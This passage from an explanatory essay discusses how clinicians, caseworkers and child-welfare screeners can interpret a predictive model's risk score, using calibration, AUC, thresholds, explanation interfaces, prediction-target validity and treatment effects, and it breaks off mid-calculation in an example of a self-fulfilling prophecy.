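# Using a model's prediction in a decision: what to do with it and how much weight to give it

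## The two questions a prediction leaves open

A predictive model is a computer program that takes the known facts of a case and estimates something nobody knows yet, such as whether a patient has cancer or whether a defendant will commit another offence. Developers build it from records of past cases. Hospitals, courts and welfare agencies give the estimates to the people who make the final decision, who must then work out what to do with an estimate and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. Both are decision-guidance questions, and even a very accurate model may not answer them.

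Suppose a patient has a lump, and a model gives her a 14% chance of cancer. Her clinician must decide whether to order a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a piece of the tissue for examination. A biopsy hurts, costs money and occasionally causes complications, but skipping it may leave a cancer to grow.

ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. A common recommendation is to choose advanced surgery at 10% or above. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. Some of these clinicians would therefore choose the advanced operation for a woman with a score of 14%, and others the conservative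 one, without any of them misreading the score. They differ over how many unnecessary operations they would accept for each cancer treated: up to nineteen at a threshold of 5%, nine at 10%, and one and a half at 40%. The threshold can be calculated from this trade-off, which the score does not include.

Suppose the clinician has chosen 10% as her threshold for a biopsy, so a prediction of 14% favours one, but she has examined the patient and thinks the lump is a harmless cyst. What should she do? In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) presented similar conflicts to ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. In one scenario, an alarm warned of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient whose clinician had not suspected it. In the other, the model ranked a patient who looked generally well as high risk. The clinicians wanted to know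 which variables lay behind the output and what information the model had lacked, such as part of the patient's history. A junior intensive-care doctor said that a score on its own was "just a number" and would count for less in the final decision than a number whose meaning the doctor understood.

The ten participants already knew something about machine learning and were discussing imaginary cases, so the study is evidence of what informed doctors expect to want, not of what would help them. A score that a doctor does not understand may still deserve more weight than the doctor's own impression, so the junior doctor's reaction, though understandable, does not settle how much weight to give the score.

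### What 14% means

The prediction is the model's output for this patient, here 14%. The prediction target is the outcome the developers trained the model to predict. For the lump, it might be "a cancer diagnosis on the patient's record within a year". This is close but not identical to what the clinician cares about, which is whether the patient has a cancer that will harm her if untreated.

The 14% is a probability, best read as a claim that about 14 in 100 patients given this score have the outcome. It does not measure how advanced the cancer is or how likely the model is to be right. A benign biopsy doesn't refute the score, because if the score is sound, about 86 of those 100 patients will have benign biopsies.

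The score is sound in this sense if it is well calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 new patients, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, they found 23% more cancers than the model had predicted in total. The model underestimated risk across nearly the whole range of scores, so a woman in that population with a score of 14% probably had a risk higher than 14%.

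Good calibration, too, is a property of groups. Suppose a third of the patients given a 14% risk have a family history of the disease and a true rate of 26%, while the rest have no family history and a rate of 8%. The average is 14%, so the model is well calibrated for the group even though 14% is wrong for every patient in it. A stricter standard, strong calibration, requires predicted and actual rates to match for every combination of inputs, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unachievable in practice.

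Developers most often quote a different statistic, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91 on the new patients. But the AUC measures only ranking. Van Calster and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which every ADNEX probability is divided by 100. The AUC would stay at 0.91, while the patient at 14% would drop to 0.14%, where no clinician would operate.

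*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models used to predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, based on results from 2 million patients. The models had nearly the same AUC, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206. A doctor who compared the models on AUC would have had a slight reason to choose Framingham, even though it would select nearly twice as many men for treatment. The paper also notes that researchers validating models check calibration far less often than ranking.

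Good calibration and a high AUC do not show that a model should guide decisions. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX put 578 of the 894 women in the high-risk group, 164 of them with benign tumours, and put 20 women with cancer in the low-risk group. Someone has to judge whether that balance of errors is acceptable, because neither calibration nor the AUC reflects the consequences of either kind of error.

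An explanation is information about how the model arrived at its output. One common form lists feature contributions, the amounts by which each input moves the prediction away from the average prediction. If the average patient scores 6% and this patient scores 14%, the explanation might list plus 5 points for the size of the lump, plus 4 for age, and minus 1 for a normal blood test. Another form, the counterfactual explanation, gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For instance, a lump 4 millimetres smaller would have brought the score under 10%. Either form could be useful to the clinician, but neither contains a threshold or shows whether 5 points was the right amount for size.

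Reliance is how often a person follows the model when the person's own judgement differs from it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, write it as

$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$

where $a$ is the action taken, $y^{AI}$ is the model's recommendation and $y^{H}$ is what the person would have chosen without it. Cases of agreement drop out, since they reveal nothing about whom the person followed. For the biopsy the formula has an awkward consequence. A score of 14% isn't a recommendation until somebody sets a threshold. At 10% it amounts to "biopsy" and the sceptical clinician disagrees with it; at 20% it amounts to "no biopsy" and she agrees, though nobody's view of the lump has changed. So the question of action has to come before the question of weight, at least where weight means following or overriding.

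How much should people rely on a model? Researchers have usually called reliance appropriate when people follow the model where it is correct and reject it where it is wrong. No clinician can do this on purpose, because she doesn't know whether the model is correct when she makes the decision. Guo and colleagues point out that the definition also leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with a model do better than people alone but worse than the model alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong recommendations, which under the usual definition means they followed it too much.

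They instead compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. If the clinician follows the model in 30 of 100 disagreements and the ideal decision-maker would have followed it in 60, she under-relies on it, even if some of those 30 turned out badly. If the numbers are reversed, she over-relies on it.

### Where these questions sit among users' needs

Researchers trying to make models understandable have long had trouble stating who needs to understand what. Earlier researchers sorted people by expertise (novice, expert) or role (builder, consumer) and inferred their needs from those categories. But a doctor and her patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, and they want different things from it. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) therefore describes what people know separately from what they need.

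They arrange the needs on three levels. Goals are long-term and vague, objectives are what a person is trying to get done, and tasks are the immediate steps. An objective can require several tasks, and the same task can serve several objectives. They then coded 58 papers on interpretability to see which needs each discussed. The last column below applies the scheme to the biopsy.

| Level | Need | Papers (of 58) | In the biopsy example |
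|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Understand the model | 16 | Over months, the clinician learns how the scores behave |
| Goal | Build trust in the model | 26 | The clinic comes to depend on it |
| Objective | Debug or improve the model | 21 | A radiologist reports that a new scanner inflates the scores |
| Objective | Comply with standards or regulations | 17 | The hospital audits the model |
| Objective | Use the output in later actions | 13 | The clinician decides what to do about 14% |
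| Objective | Justify actions that the output influenced | 21 | She tells the patient why she advised a biopsy |
| Objective | Understand how one's data is used | 6 | The patient asks which of her records went into the score |
| Objective | Learn about the domain | 10 | A researcher looks for new risk factors |
| Objective | Contest a decision | 7 | A patient challenges the refusal of a biopsy |
| Task | Assess the reliability of one prediction | 5 | Is 14% sound for this patient? |
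| Task | Detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour | 8 | Do scores run low for one ethnic group? |
| Task | Understand the extent of the information used | 6 | Did family history go in? |
| Task | Understand the influence of different factors | 11 | How much did the size of the lump add? |
| Task | Understand the model's strengths and limits | 5 | Does it do badly on patients under 40? |

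Both decision-guidance questions fall under one objective, using the output in later actions. Suresh and colleagues describe this objective as relating the output to decisions a person can take, or understanding how much weight to give it. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a bank of questions that users ask about AI. A product designer told them that users had a similar question, "what do I need to do with this output".

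Thirteen papers out of 58 is a modest share, and not all thirteen address the clinician's problem of weighing a model's output against their own judgement. Some concern people who want to learn what to change so that a lender will approve them next time, or learners of sign language who use a model's feedback to correct their movements. Suresh and colleagues gathered the papers through keyword searches, citations and earlier surveys, and left out technical papers that did not discuss users. The counts therefore show what researchers had been writing about by 2021, not how often a doctor or a judge asks each question.

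Two of the tasks bear most directly on how much weight to give a prediction, and they tie for the fewest papers in the table, with five each. One is assessing the reliability of a single patient's prediction. The other is knowing the model's strengths and limits across kinds of patient, which the clinician can learn before she meets any of them. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews by Carrie Cai and her co-workers in which doctors consistently asked for a tool's specific limitations so that they could allow for them when deciding. Knowing these limitations helps the clinician judge individual predictions. If she knows that the model does badly on patients under 40, and this patient is 36, she has a reason to doubt this 14% that she would not have for a patient of 60, but she still doesn't know whether the true figure is higher or lower.

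### The questions a user has to answer

Put in the clinician's own terms, the objective and its tasks come down to five questions.

1. Does the predicted outcome bear on my decision? If the model predicts a recorded diagnosis, it will count slow tumours that would never have troubled the patient, and miss cancers that no doctor ever found.
2. At what score should I act?
3. How reliable is this prediction for this case? A good average over thousands of patients is compatible with a bad estimate for a patient of an unusual kind.
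4. What do I know that the model does not? The clinician has felt the lump move under her fingers, and perhaps the model had only a scan and an age to go on. Facts like this are her private information. They are a reason to depart from the score only so far as they bear on cancer and the scan hasn't already captured them.
5. What do I do when we disagree? She can follow the model, overrule it, order a cheaper test first or ask a colleague.

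A hospital can set the target and the threshold before seeing any patients. The other questions come up during the consultation, often with little time to answer them. A standing rule, such as getting a second opinion on every disagreement, can reduce how much has to be decided then.

### Advice and reasons

The person making the decision faces all five questions. The person it affects may be owed reasons. The table lists justifying an action and contesting a decision as separate objectives, and the grounds for them are partly legal and moral. Suresh and colleagues cite the right to contest an automated decision under European data protection law, and the argument that respect for people's autonomy requires telling them the reasons for a decision.

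In practice, giving advice and stating reasons overlap. The clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed saw explanation mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, although they also wanted it to inform their next step. But advice is good if it leads to better decisions, whereas a statement of reasons is good if it is true and the person can understand and dispute it. A clinician can give an honest account of a poor decision, and a list of feature contributions might serve well for that account without improving the decision. The subject here is advice.

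Reasons and advice differ more in their purpose than in who needs them. A defendant does not choose his own sentence, so he is owed reasons rather than advice. The patient with the lump is owed reasons for her clinician's recommendation, but she can refuse the biopsy, so she also needs advice on what to do about the 14%.

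## Finding out what the users need to know

An emergency doctor, a child welfare worker and a shipping manager may all have to act on a model's score, but they differ in how much time they have, what else they know about the case and what they can do next. An organisation that introduces a model therefore has to find out which questions its own staff need answered. It can start by asking them, but people who have never worked with a model find it hard to imagine what they would want from one, and some of what they ask for would mislead them.

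The procedure below starts with observing users, then moves to asking them what they need to know, and ends with a check. It combines the design process in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) with the fieldwork in *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which describes a tool built to help child welfare workers use a risk score.

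1. Watch people do the work without the model. Note how long they spend on a case, which facts they weigh and what they call them.
2. Give them past cases with the model's score and watch again, especially when they disagree with it.
3. Collect their questions. Ask what the model would have to answer to be useful, why they want to know, and what a good answer would look like.
4. Sort the questions, and keep with each one the reason the person gave for asking it.
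5. Mock up answers to the most important questions.
6. Show the mock-ups to the users and find out what they conclude from them. Drop any that lead to false conclusions.

Interviews suit the third step. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a guideline for software teams, cites an industrial case study in which interviews yielded the most distinct needs per participant for the time spent. Surveys yielded more needs in total, but with more repetition. Participants also came up with more needs, and more varied ones, when the researchers let them speak freely before showing them a list of categories.

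### What people ask, and why

Liao and colleagues tried their process on a model that predicts adverse events in healthcare, such as an unplanned admission to hospital. They interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. They spent the first half of each interview asking how the participant judged a patient's risk and what they did to prevent admissions, then asked what they would want to know from a model. The participants came up with 54 questions, between three and twelve each.

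The participant who asked twelve questions had long experience with AI systems, so a short list may reflect inexperience more than a lack of need. She asked why the patient's risk was high and what the main factors were. She also asked whether she could adjust the patient's care and what had worked for patients with the same risk profile. Finally, she asked which algorithm the developers had chosen and which patients were in the training data. These last two questions were about how much weight to give the model. She explained that she wanted to know when to rely on her own experience instead.

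The team sorted such questions using the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, which Liao and colleagues had published in 2020. The table applies its nine main categories to the patient with a 14% risk of cancer, and the last column gives the kind of answer that the 2021 design process recommends.

| Category | Example | Recommended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which patients did the developers train the model on? | Source, size and coverage of the training data |
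| Output | What should I do with the 14%? | What the output covers and how to use it in later steps |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Accuracy, uncertainty of each prediction, known limits |
| How | How does it reach its predictions in general? | The main factors or rules |
| Why | Why did this patient get 14%? | The factors behind this prediction, or similar patients |
| Why not | Why is she not under 10%? | The facts that keep her score where it is |
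| How to be that | What would put her under 10%? | Changes to the inputs that would alter the prediction |
| How to still be this | What could differ without moving her under 10%? | Ranges of inputs that leave the result the same |
| What if | What if she were ten years older? | The new prediction |

Liao and colleagues based most of these categories on what existing techniques could explain. They then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about the questions that users of their products asked. The interviews contained 170 user questions, and the categories covered 124 of them. The researchers set aside 22 that applied only to one product and sorted the remaining 24 into five more forms, including questions about how the system would change over time and what other people had experienced with it.

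The most common questions in the output category were about how best to use the output. Researchers who develop explanation techniques had largely neglected this category. The 2021 guide matches most categories to algorithms, but for output it offers only templates for written documentation. An algorithm that computes which factors raised a score doesn't determine what staff should do at a score of 14%, so someone in the organisation has to decide that and write it down.

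One practitioner worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries for supply-chain managers. The managers needed to know why a delivery would be late, because their next step depended on the reason. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. An explanation of the model doesn't always provide the cause of the delay. A list of factors might show that a storm warning raised the prediction, which would help, or that the name of the port raised it, which wouldn't tell the manager whom to call.

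The practitioners repeatedly ranked questions about performance at the bottom, and they dismissed confidence scores because users did not know what to do with them. But users still wanted to know whether the model was good enough for a given purpose, so reliability is still worth presenting in a different form. All 20 practitioners worked for one company, mostly on products for high-stakes work, and they were reporting what they remembered about their users.

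The categories can also hide what a person was asking. The hospital team filed the question about adjusting a patient's care under "how to be that", for which the recommended answer is a set of changes to the inputs that would lower the prediction. But the doctor wanted to know what would help the patient. Fewer past admissions might well lower the score, though a doctor can't change how many a patient has had. Even when the doctor can change an input, a lower prediction doesn't show that the patient would be better off. The reasons should stay with the questions during sorting because they show which questions the model can't answer and should go to a treatment guideline or a colleague instead.

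### Later versions of the question bank

Several groups have since tried the question bank on people who were not designers. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, recorded 12 art historians who thought aloud while searching museum collections with an AI image tool. The researchers added 11 questions, including what a button does, where a recommended image comes from, whether the system learns from the user and who is responsible for it. The researchers also had trouble telling some of the existing questions apart, and often matched the same remark both to a question about how the system makes predictions and to one about its overall logic. Ranking categories by the number of questions in each, as suggested in the 2021 process, is therefore reliable only if the questions are sorted correctly.

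People affected by decisions ask different questions. For *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues recruited 24 people through a job agency and an apartment complex with mainly retired residents. Each participant considered one system, either one that predicts job seekers' chances of employment or a health-monitoring wristband for older people, and had to decide whether an institution should adopt it. The researchers let everyone ask questions freely before showing them the question bank, so the bank could not influence their first questions. Participants who saw high risks asked what the institution intended by using the system, while those who saw low risks asked how the system worked.

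*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) has the longest version of the question bank, with 112 items that run from data collection to the way results reach the user. It separates the needs of domain experts, such as doctors, from those of data analysts and data scientists. *SimXAI* (2026), by contrast, used the original categories as the source of questions that participants had to answer about a model. This tests whether people can get information from a system, but not whether they need it. A long bank is a good checklist for finding gaps after the interviews, but it does not show which three questions matter to someone with five minutes.

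### What clinicians had time for

The ten clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed worked in intensive care and emergency medicine, where time is short. They wanted to see the factors behind a prediction, the changes in the patient's condition that had produced it, and how certain it was. Some suggested that the system should report only predictions with very high certainty, because staff who get too many alarms stop responding to them.

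They had less use for other kinds of explanation. Seeing similar past patients might help a doctor searching for a diagnosis, but not one responding to an emergency. Two patients can also reach the same outcome by different routes. Counterfactual explanations were too much for an intensive-care doctor to take in with only moments to act.

Tonekaboni and colleagues propose judging an explanation by whether it informs the next step, such as checking on the patient or ordering another laboratory test. Age may strongly affect a prediction, for example, but there is no point in highlighting it if the doctor would do the same for a patient of any age. This is a sensible way to choose which explanations to include in mock-ups. The researchers also found, less reassuringly, that the clinicians' continued trust depended on whether the model's alerts fitted their own judgement. If doctors trust a model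 only because it agrees with them, it will have little influence in the cases where it could correct a mistake.

### The Sibyl study

In the United States, teachers, neighbours and others report suspected child abuse to a local agency. Screeners at the agency decide whether to investigate a report or only record it. In 2018 agencies received 4.3 million reports and investigated 56% of them. They found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of the investigated cases. Failing to investigate can leave a child in danger, while an unnecessary investigation can cause a family lasting distress.

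Zytek and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors who screened reports in a Colorado county. The county was introducing a model similar to one already in use in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The model uses 461 inputs, including the child's age, past reports and court involvement, to estimate the likelihood that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. It then converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 14 does not mean a 14% chance of removal.

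The researchers began by watching the screeners work without the model. Teams spent five to ten minutes on each case, mostly going over the details, and reached a decision after a minute or two of discussion. They weighed "risk factors", such as an adult's criminal record, against "protective factors", such as a trusted adult in the child's life. Next, the 19 screeners split into three teams, and each team decided seven to nine past cases while able to see the model's score.

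From a review of 55 papers, the researchers had drawn up seven challenges that people face when they use a model's output. Four of them applied to the screeners:

- **Lack of trust.** Teams tended to disregard the score when it contradicted their intuition.
- **Difficulty reconciling disagreements.** They had no settled way to proceed. Sometimes they ignored the score, and sometimes they looked through the family's history for something that would justify it.
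- **An unclear prediction target.** One team did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.
- **Ethical concerns.** Screeners worried that people would look only at the number and stop thinking critically.

The researchers judged that the other three challenges did not apply. The consequences of each decision were clear because screeners' training covered them, and accountability was clear because it always rested with people. The researchers ruled out the seventh challenge, an unhelpful prediction target (one that is irrelevant to the decision), because the developers had designed the model to provide relevant information. This is the weakest of the three judgements because it rests on the developers' intention, and one of the developers was also an author of the study.

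Zytek and colleagues then mocked up five interfaces and showed them to the screeners. They later tested four, first with 12 data scientists and social scientists who had no screening experience, and then with 13 of the screeners. The percentages are the shares of case analyses in which participants marked an interface as helpful.

| Interface | What it showed | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
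| Case-Specific Details | How much each factor raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | The new score if the user changed up to four factors | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor Distributions | Typical facts about children with a given score, and the percentage removed from home | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Global Factor Importance | The factors that mattered most across all cases | 0% | 0% |
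| Similar Cases | The histories of children with similar facts on file | Not tested | Not tested |

The screeners rejected Similar Cases for use in live decisions. Their profession discourages deciding one case by its resemblance to another, which can introduce bias or turn a prediction into a self-fulfilling prophecy. If screeners treated a family more severely because a similar family had lost a child, that decision could become a precedent for the next case. County officials thought the interface might still help them review unusual predictions afterwards.

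The same display can suit other work. Staff who monitored wind turbines for worn brake pads asked to see similar past readings and their outcomes (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*). One likely reason for the difference is that a brake pad's failure is a physical event, whereas removing a child is a human decision, and past decisions may have been wrong.

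In interviews, the screeners had asked for a what-if tool like the Sandbox because they wanted to know what could change about a child's situation to reduce the risk. Once they saw the mock-up, they feared that users would take its results as advice to act, or as an explanation of what causes harm to children. The model's predictions were based on which facts tend to accompany removal, so they couldn't show what would happen if someone changed those facts. The screeners thought the tool might suit a supervisor reviewing decisions, but not a team in the middle of a case.

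Users will not always notice such a problem, so asking whether they like a mock-up is not enough. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), interviewers asked participants four questions that no single explanation could answer correctly, then asked how they had reached their answers. A design team can use the same method. If users of a what-if tool confidently name an action that would protect the child, the tool has misled them.

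The screeners found the two remaining interfaces too detailed for live decisions but possibly useful in training. One of them, Factor Distributions, included the percentage of children at each score who were removed from home. This is close to the information that the team that did not understand the score had lacked. The agency could show that percentage beside the score, without the rest of the interface.

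Participants clearly preferred Case-Specific Details, which had benefited most from the early observation. The researchers labelled the factors "risk" and "protective", because screeners were unlikely to call a rise in risk "positive", and let users place the two lists side by side, as they did in their own discussions. After the tests, the researchers cut the display from over 400 factors to the ten with the largest contributions. Some entries remained puzzling. One participant could not understand how two parents' missing dates of birth, which had lowered the score, protected a child.

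The screeners said that the display was helpful in 91.8% of their 73 analyses. The study could not measure whether it led to better decisions, because the researchers had paired real descriptions of past reports with artificial data that had no real outcomes. The non-experts found the display helpful almost as often, but they reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the experts. One non-expert who could not follow a case wrote that they would "completely defer to the model". A helpfulness rating therefore doesn't show whether someone weighed the score or gave up and followed it.

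The experts' most common reason for trusting the model, given in ten of the 53 answers the researchers sorted, was that the score agreed with the screener's intuition. So the display may have reassured screeners more than it helped them resolve disagreements, one of the problems they had started with.

### A what-if tool for diabetes risk

In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public the kind of tool the screeners had been wary of. It showed an estimated risk of type 2 diabetes beside the population average, a chart of the factors behind the estimate, and controls for age, weight and smoking. The 15 participants were classmates, colleagues and relatives of the researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. They explored sample data and imagined it was their own.

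The weight control confused people. One participant expected the risk to fall as weight fell but saw it rise, and another lost confidence when smoking made no difference. The control changed weight but left related values such as cholesterol fixed, so users could create combinations unlike those of any real patient in the training data. One participant planned to check afterwards whether weight really had the effect shown. The screeners had feared that users would believe such a tool too readily. Some users here doubted it, but whether users believed it or not, they could not safely treat it as a guide to action.

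Participants generally understood the interface better than they thought they did. In the part about changing inputs, eight of the nine people whose ratings the researchers compared scored higher on understanding than they had rated themselves. Many still wanted guidance they could act on. One said the tool offered no proactive advice, and another had learned that the subject deserved attention but not whether to eat more or less. People can therefore understand a risk display and still not know what to do. The study cannot show how common this wish for guidance is among patients, because it had so few participants and they had no personal results at stake.

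The researchers suggest letting users vary their diet or exercise instead of their weight. Diet and exercise are closer to choices that people can make, but a model that has only learned to predict diabetes still would not show what a change of diet does. The designers would need evidence from people who changed their diet, such as the results of a clinical trial.

Some participants lacked more basic information, such as whether the percentage meant that a person had diabetes now or might develop it later. One asked whether it covered the next ten years or a lifetime. A 30% risk over ten years is far more urgent than a 30% risk over a lifetime, and participants could not have learned which one was meant from a chart of contributing factors.

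## Checking that the predicted outcome bears on the decision

A user can understand what a percentage refers to and still be looking at the wrong outcome. Before an organisation shows a score to its staff, it can check whether the model predicts the outcome they care about, whether the people at highest risk are the ones who would benefit from action, and whether acting on the prediction will change the outcome. Good calibration and a high AUC don't establish any of this, because both compare predictions with recorded outcomes under whatever treatment people were receiving at the time.

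### Is the target what the decision-maker cares about?

American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. One widely used algorithm predicted each patient's health care costs as a stand-in for need, since sicker patients usually cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on white patients with the same needs. The paper estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

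The algorithm could have predicted costs perfectly and still had this effect. Of two equally ill patients, one might see a specialist every month while the other lives far from a clinic and rarely goes. The second patient will probably cost less next year, so a lower score would predict her costs correctly but understate her need for care. Testing the model against cost records can't reveal this mistake. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness.

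Social scientists call a measure valid if it measures what its designer intended. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, apply this idea to predictive models and sketch a series of questions for an agency to answer before it builds or uses one. They suggest that the agency imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future and decide what to ask it. A child welfare screener might ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency then lists the outcomes in its records and works out how each differs from the oracle's answer, and for whom the difference is likely to be largest.

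| Decision | Question for the oracle | Recorded outcome | How they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer extra medical help | How ill will the patient be? | Health care costs | Health systems spend less on Black patients with the same needs |
| Release a defendant before trial | Will he commit a crime? | A new arrest | Police don't detect every crime, and arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that are about equally common across groups |
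| Investigate a report about a child | Will the child suffer harm or neglect? | Another report within six months | People are more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the true risk |
| Investigate a report about a child | Will the child suffer harm or neglect? | Removal from home within two years | The agency observes this only for families it investigates |

Some evidence supports using removal from home as the outcome to predict, as the Colorado model does. Coston and colleagues cite research on the Allegheny County tool, which found that children with high removal scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. The agency does not decide which children get injured, so this suggests the score reflects harm as well as the agency's own habits. The evidence is incomplete, since a neglected child may never have an injury that needs treatment.

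A target can also be valid but leave out part of what matters. Screeners want to protect children from immediate danger and from long-term neglect. A model that predicts only one of these may do well when tested on that outcome but worse on the two combined, a problem that Coston and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. Screeners who use such a model need to know which risk it leaves out, because they will have to assess that risk themselves.

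The questions are only an outline, illustrated with hypothetical answers, and the researchers say practitioners should help develop it. Nobody has yet shown that agencies choose better targets by using the questions. But the exercise takes little effort. Few doctors would ask an oracle about a patient's bills, so it would probably have exposed the problem with the health care algorithm.

### Does a high risk mean a large benefit?

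Suppose a clinic wants to prevent heart attacks and has room to treat one more patient, and a model correctly ranks patients by their risk of having one. Treatment would reduce Patient X's risk from 40% to 38% and Patient Y's from 20% to 10%. If the clinic chooses the patient with the highest risk, it will treat X, although Y would benefit more. Treating 100 patients like X would prevent two heart attacks, while treating 100 like Y would prevent ten.

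Ranking by risk works if treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. If it removed a quarter of each patient's risk, X's risk would fall from 40% to 30% and Y's from 20% to 15%, so X would be the right choice. A clinic that treats the highest-risk patients first is assuming that they benefit most from the treatment. It should look for evidence of this, such as a clinical trial that reports the effect separately for patients at low and high risk.

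Some decisions need only a forecast. In 2015 Jon Kleinberg and co-authors called these "prediction policy problems" and contrasted deciding whether to take an umbrella with deciding whether to perform a rain dance. A good forecast is enough for the umbrella decision, because taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather and people already know what umbrellas do. Someone considering a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which they can't learn from a weather forecast. The biopsy decision from the first section is largely like the umbrella decision, because a biopsy doesn't change whether the lump is cancerous. Choosing a treatment for the cancer also requires knowing what each treatment does, because treatment is meant to change what happens next.

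Doctors often use ordinary prediction models to make treatment decisions. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) examines three common ways of handling past treatments when developing a model and shows how each can mislead a doctor who is choosing a treatment.

**Ignoring treatment.** If the developers ignore which patients received treatment, the model predicts risk under the care that patients were getting at the time. In one project, researchers predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk because few of them had died, thanks to the effective intensive care they had often received. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

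QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a similar weakness. Its developers did not account for people who started taking statins during the study. A patient may therefore have a low score partly because similar people later took the drug she is now considering.

**Including treatment as an input.** The PREDICT model estimates five-year cardiovascular risk from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it gives a risk of 11%. If the user changes the medication input to "no", the risk falls to 8%. The estimate is higher with medication because doctors tend to prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model leaves out. The difference is therefore not a reason for her to stop taking it. A what-if display built on such a model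 would encourage users to mistake differences like this for the effect of treatment.

A study of the records of more than 17 million British adults found that, in a model with many other inputs, current smokers had a lower risk of dying from Covid-19. The researchers warned against reading this as cause and effect, but policy-makers initially took it to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost excluded smokers from its shielding policies. Smokers probably appeared to be at lower risk because the other inputs included respiratory disease. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so adjusting for it hides part of the harm that smoking does.

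**Using only treated or only untreated patients.** In ECMO, a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. A review found 58 studies of models that predicted how ECMO patients would fare, all based only on patients who had received it. In eleven of them, the stated main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO. Such models can't show how a patient would do without ECMO, which doctors need to know to make that decision.

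Van Geloven and colleagues recommend "predictions under interventions", which estimate a patient's risk under each available option. For X, the doctor would see a risk of 40% without treatment and 38% with it. For Y, the figures would be 20% and 10%. Randomised trials are the most straightforward source of such estimates, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Developers who use ordinary medical records have to account for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, including reasons a doctor may never have written down. Coston and colleagues note that developers who suspect something important is missing can still estimate a range for the risk. If even this is impossible, van Geloven and colleagues suggest keeping the model for other purposes, such as planning care or offering patients psychological support.

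Even when a model estimates the effect of each option, people may not use the estimates. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study in employment services. Researchers gave a randomly chosen group of caseworkers a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker based on its estimated effect, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

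### Will acting on the prediction change the outcome?

A doctor who treats a patient because of a high predicted risk hopes to prevent the predicted outcome, but one who withholds treatment because the outlook is poor may help bring it about. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model's ranking of patients can look just as good, or better, after its use has harmed patients.

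In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 patients all receive a treatment, and 80 survive in group A and 40 in group B. A model trained on their records predicts an 80% chance of survival for new patients like those in group A and 40% for new patients like those in group B. Because the treatment is unpleasant and the outlook for patients like those in group B seems hopeless, doctors stop giving it to them. Only ten of the next 100 such patients survive, while treatment and survival stay the same for patients like those in group A.

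With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of the proportion of survivors who were in group A and the proportion of deaths that were in group B. Before the change, 80 of the 120 survivors were in group A and 60 of the 80 deaths were in group B. Afterwards, the figures were 80 of 90 and 90 of 110.

$\text{AUC}_{\text{before}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{80}{120} + \frac{60}{80}\right) \approx 0.71$

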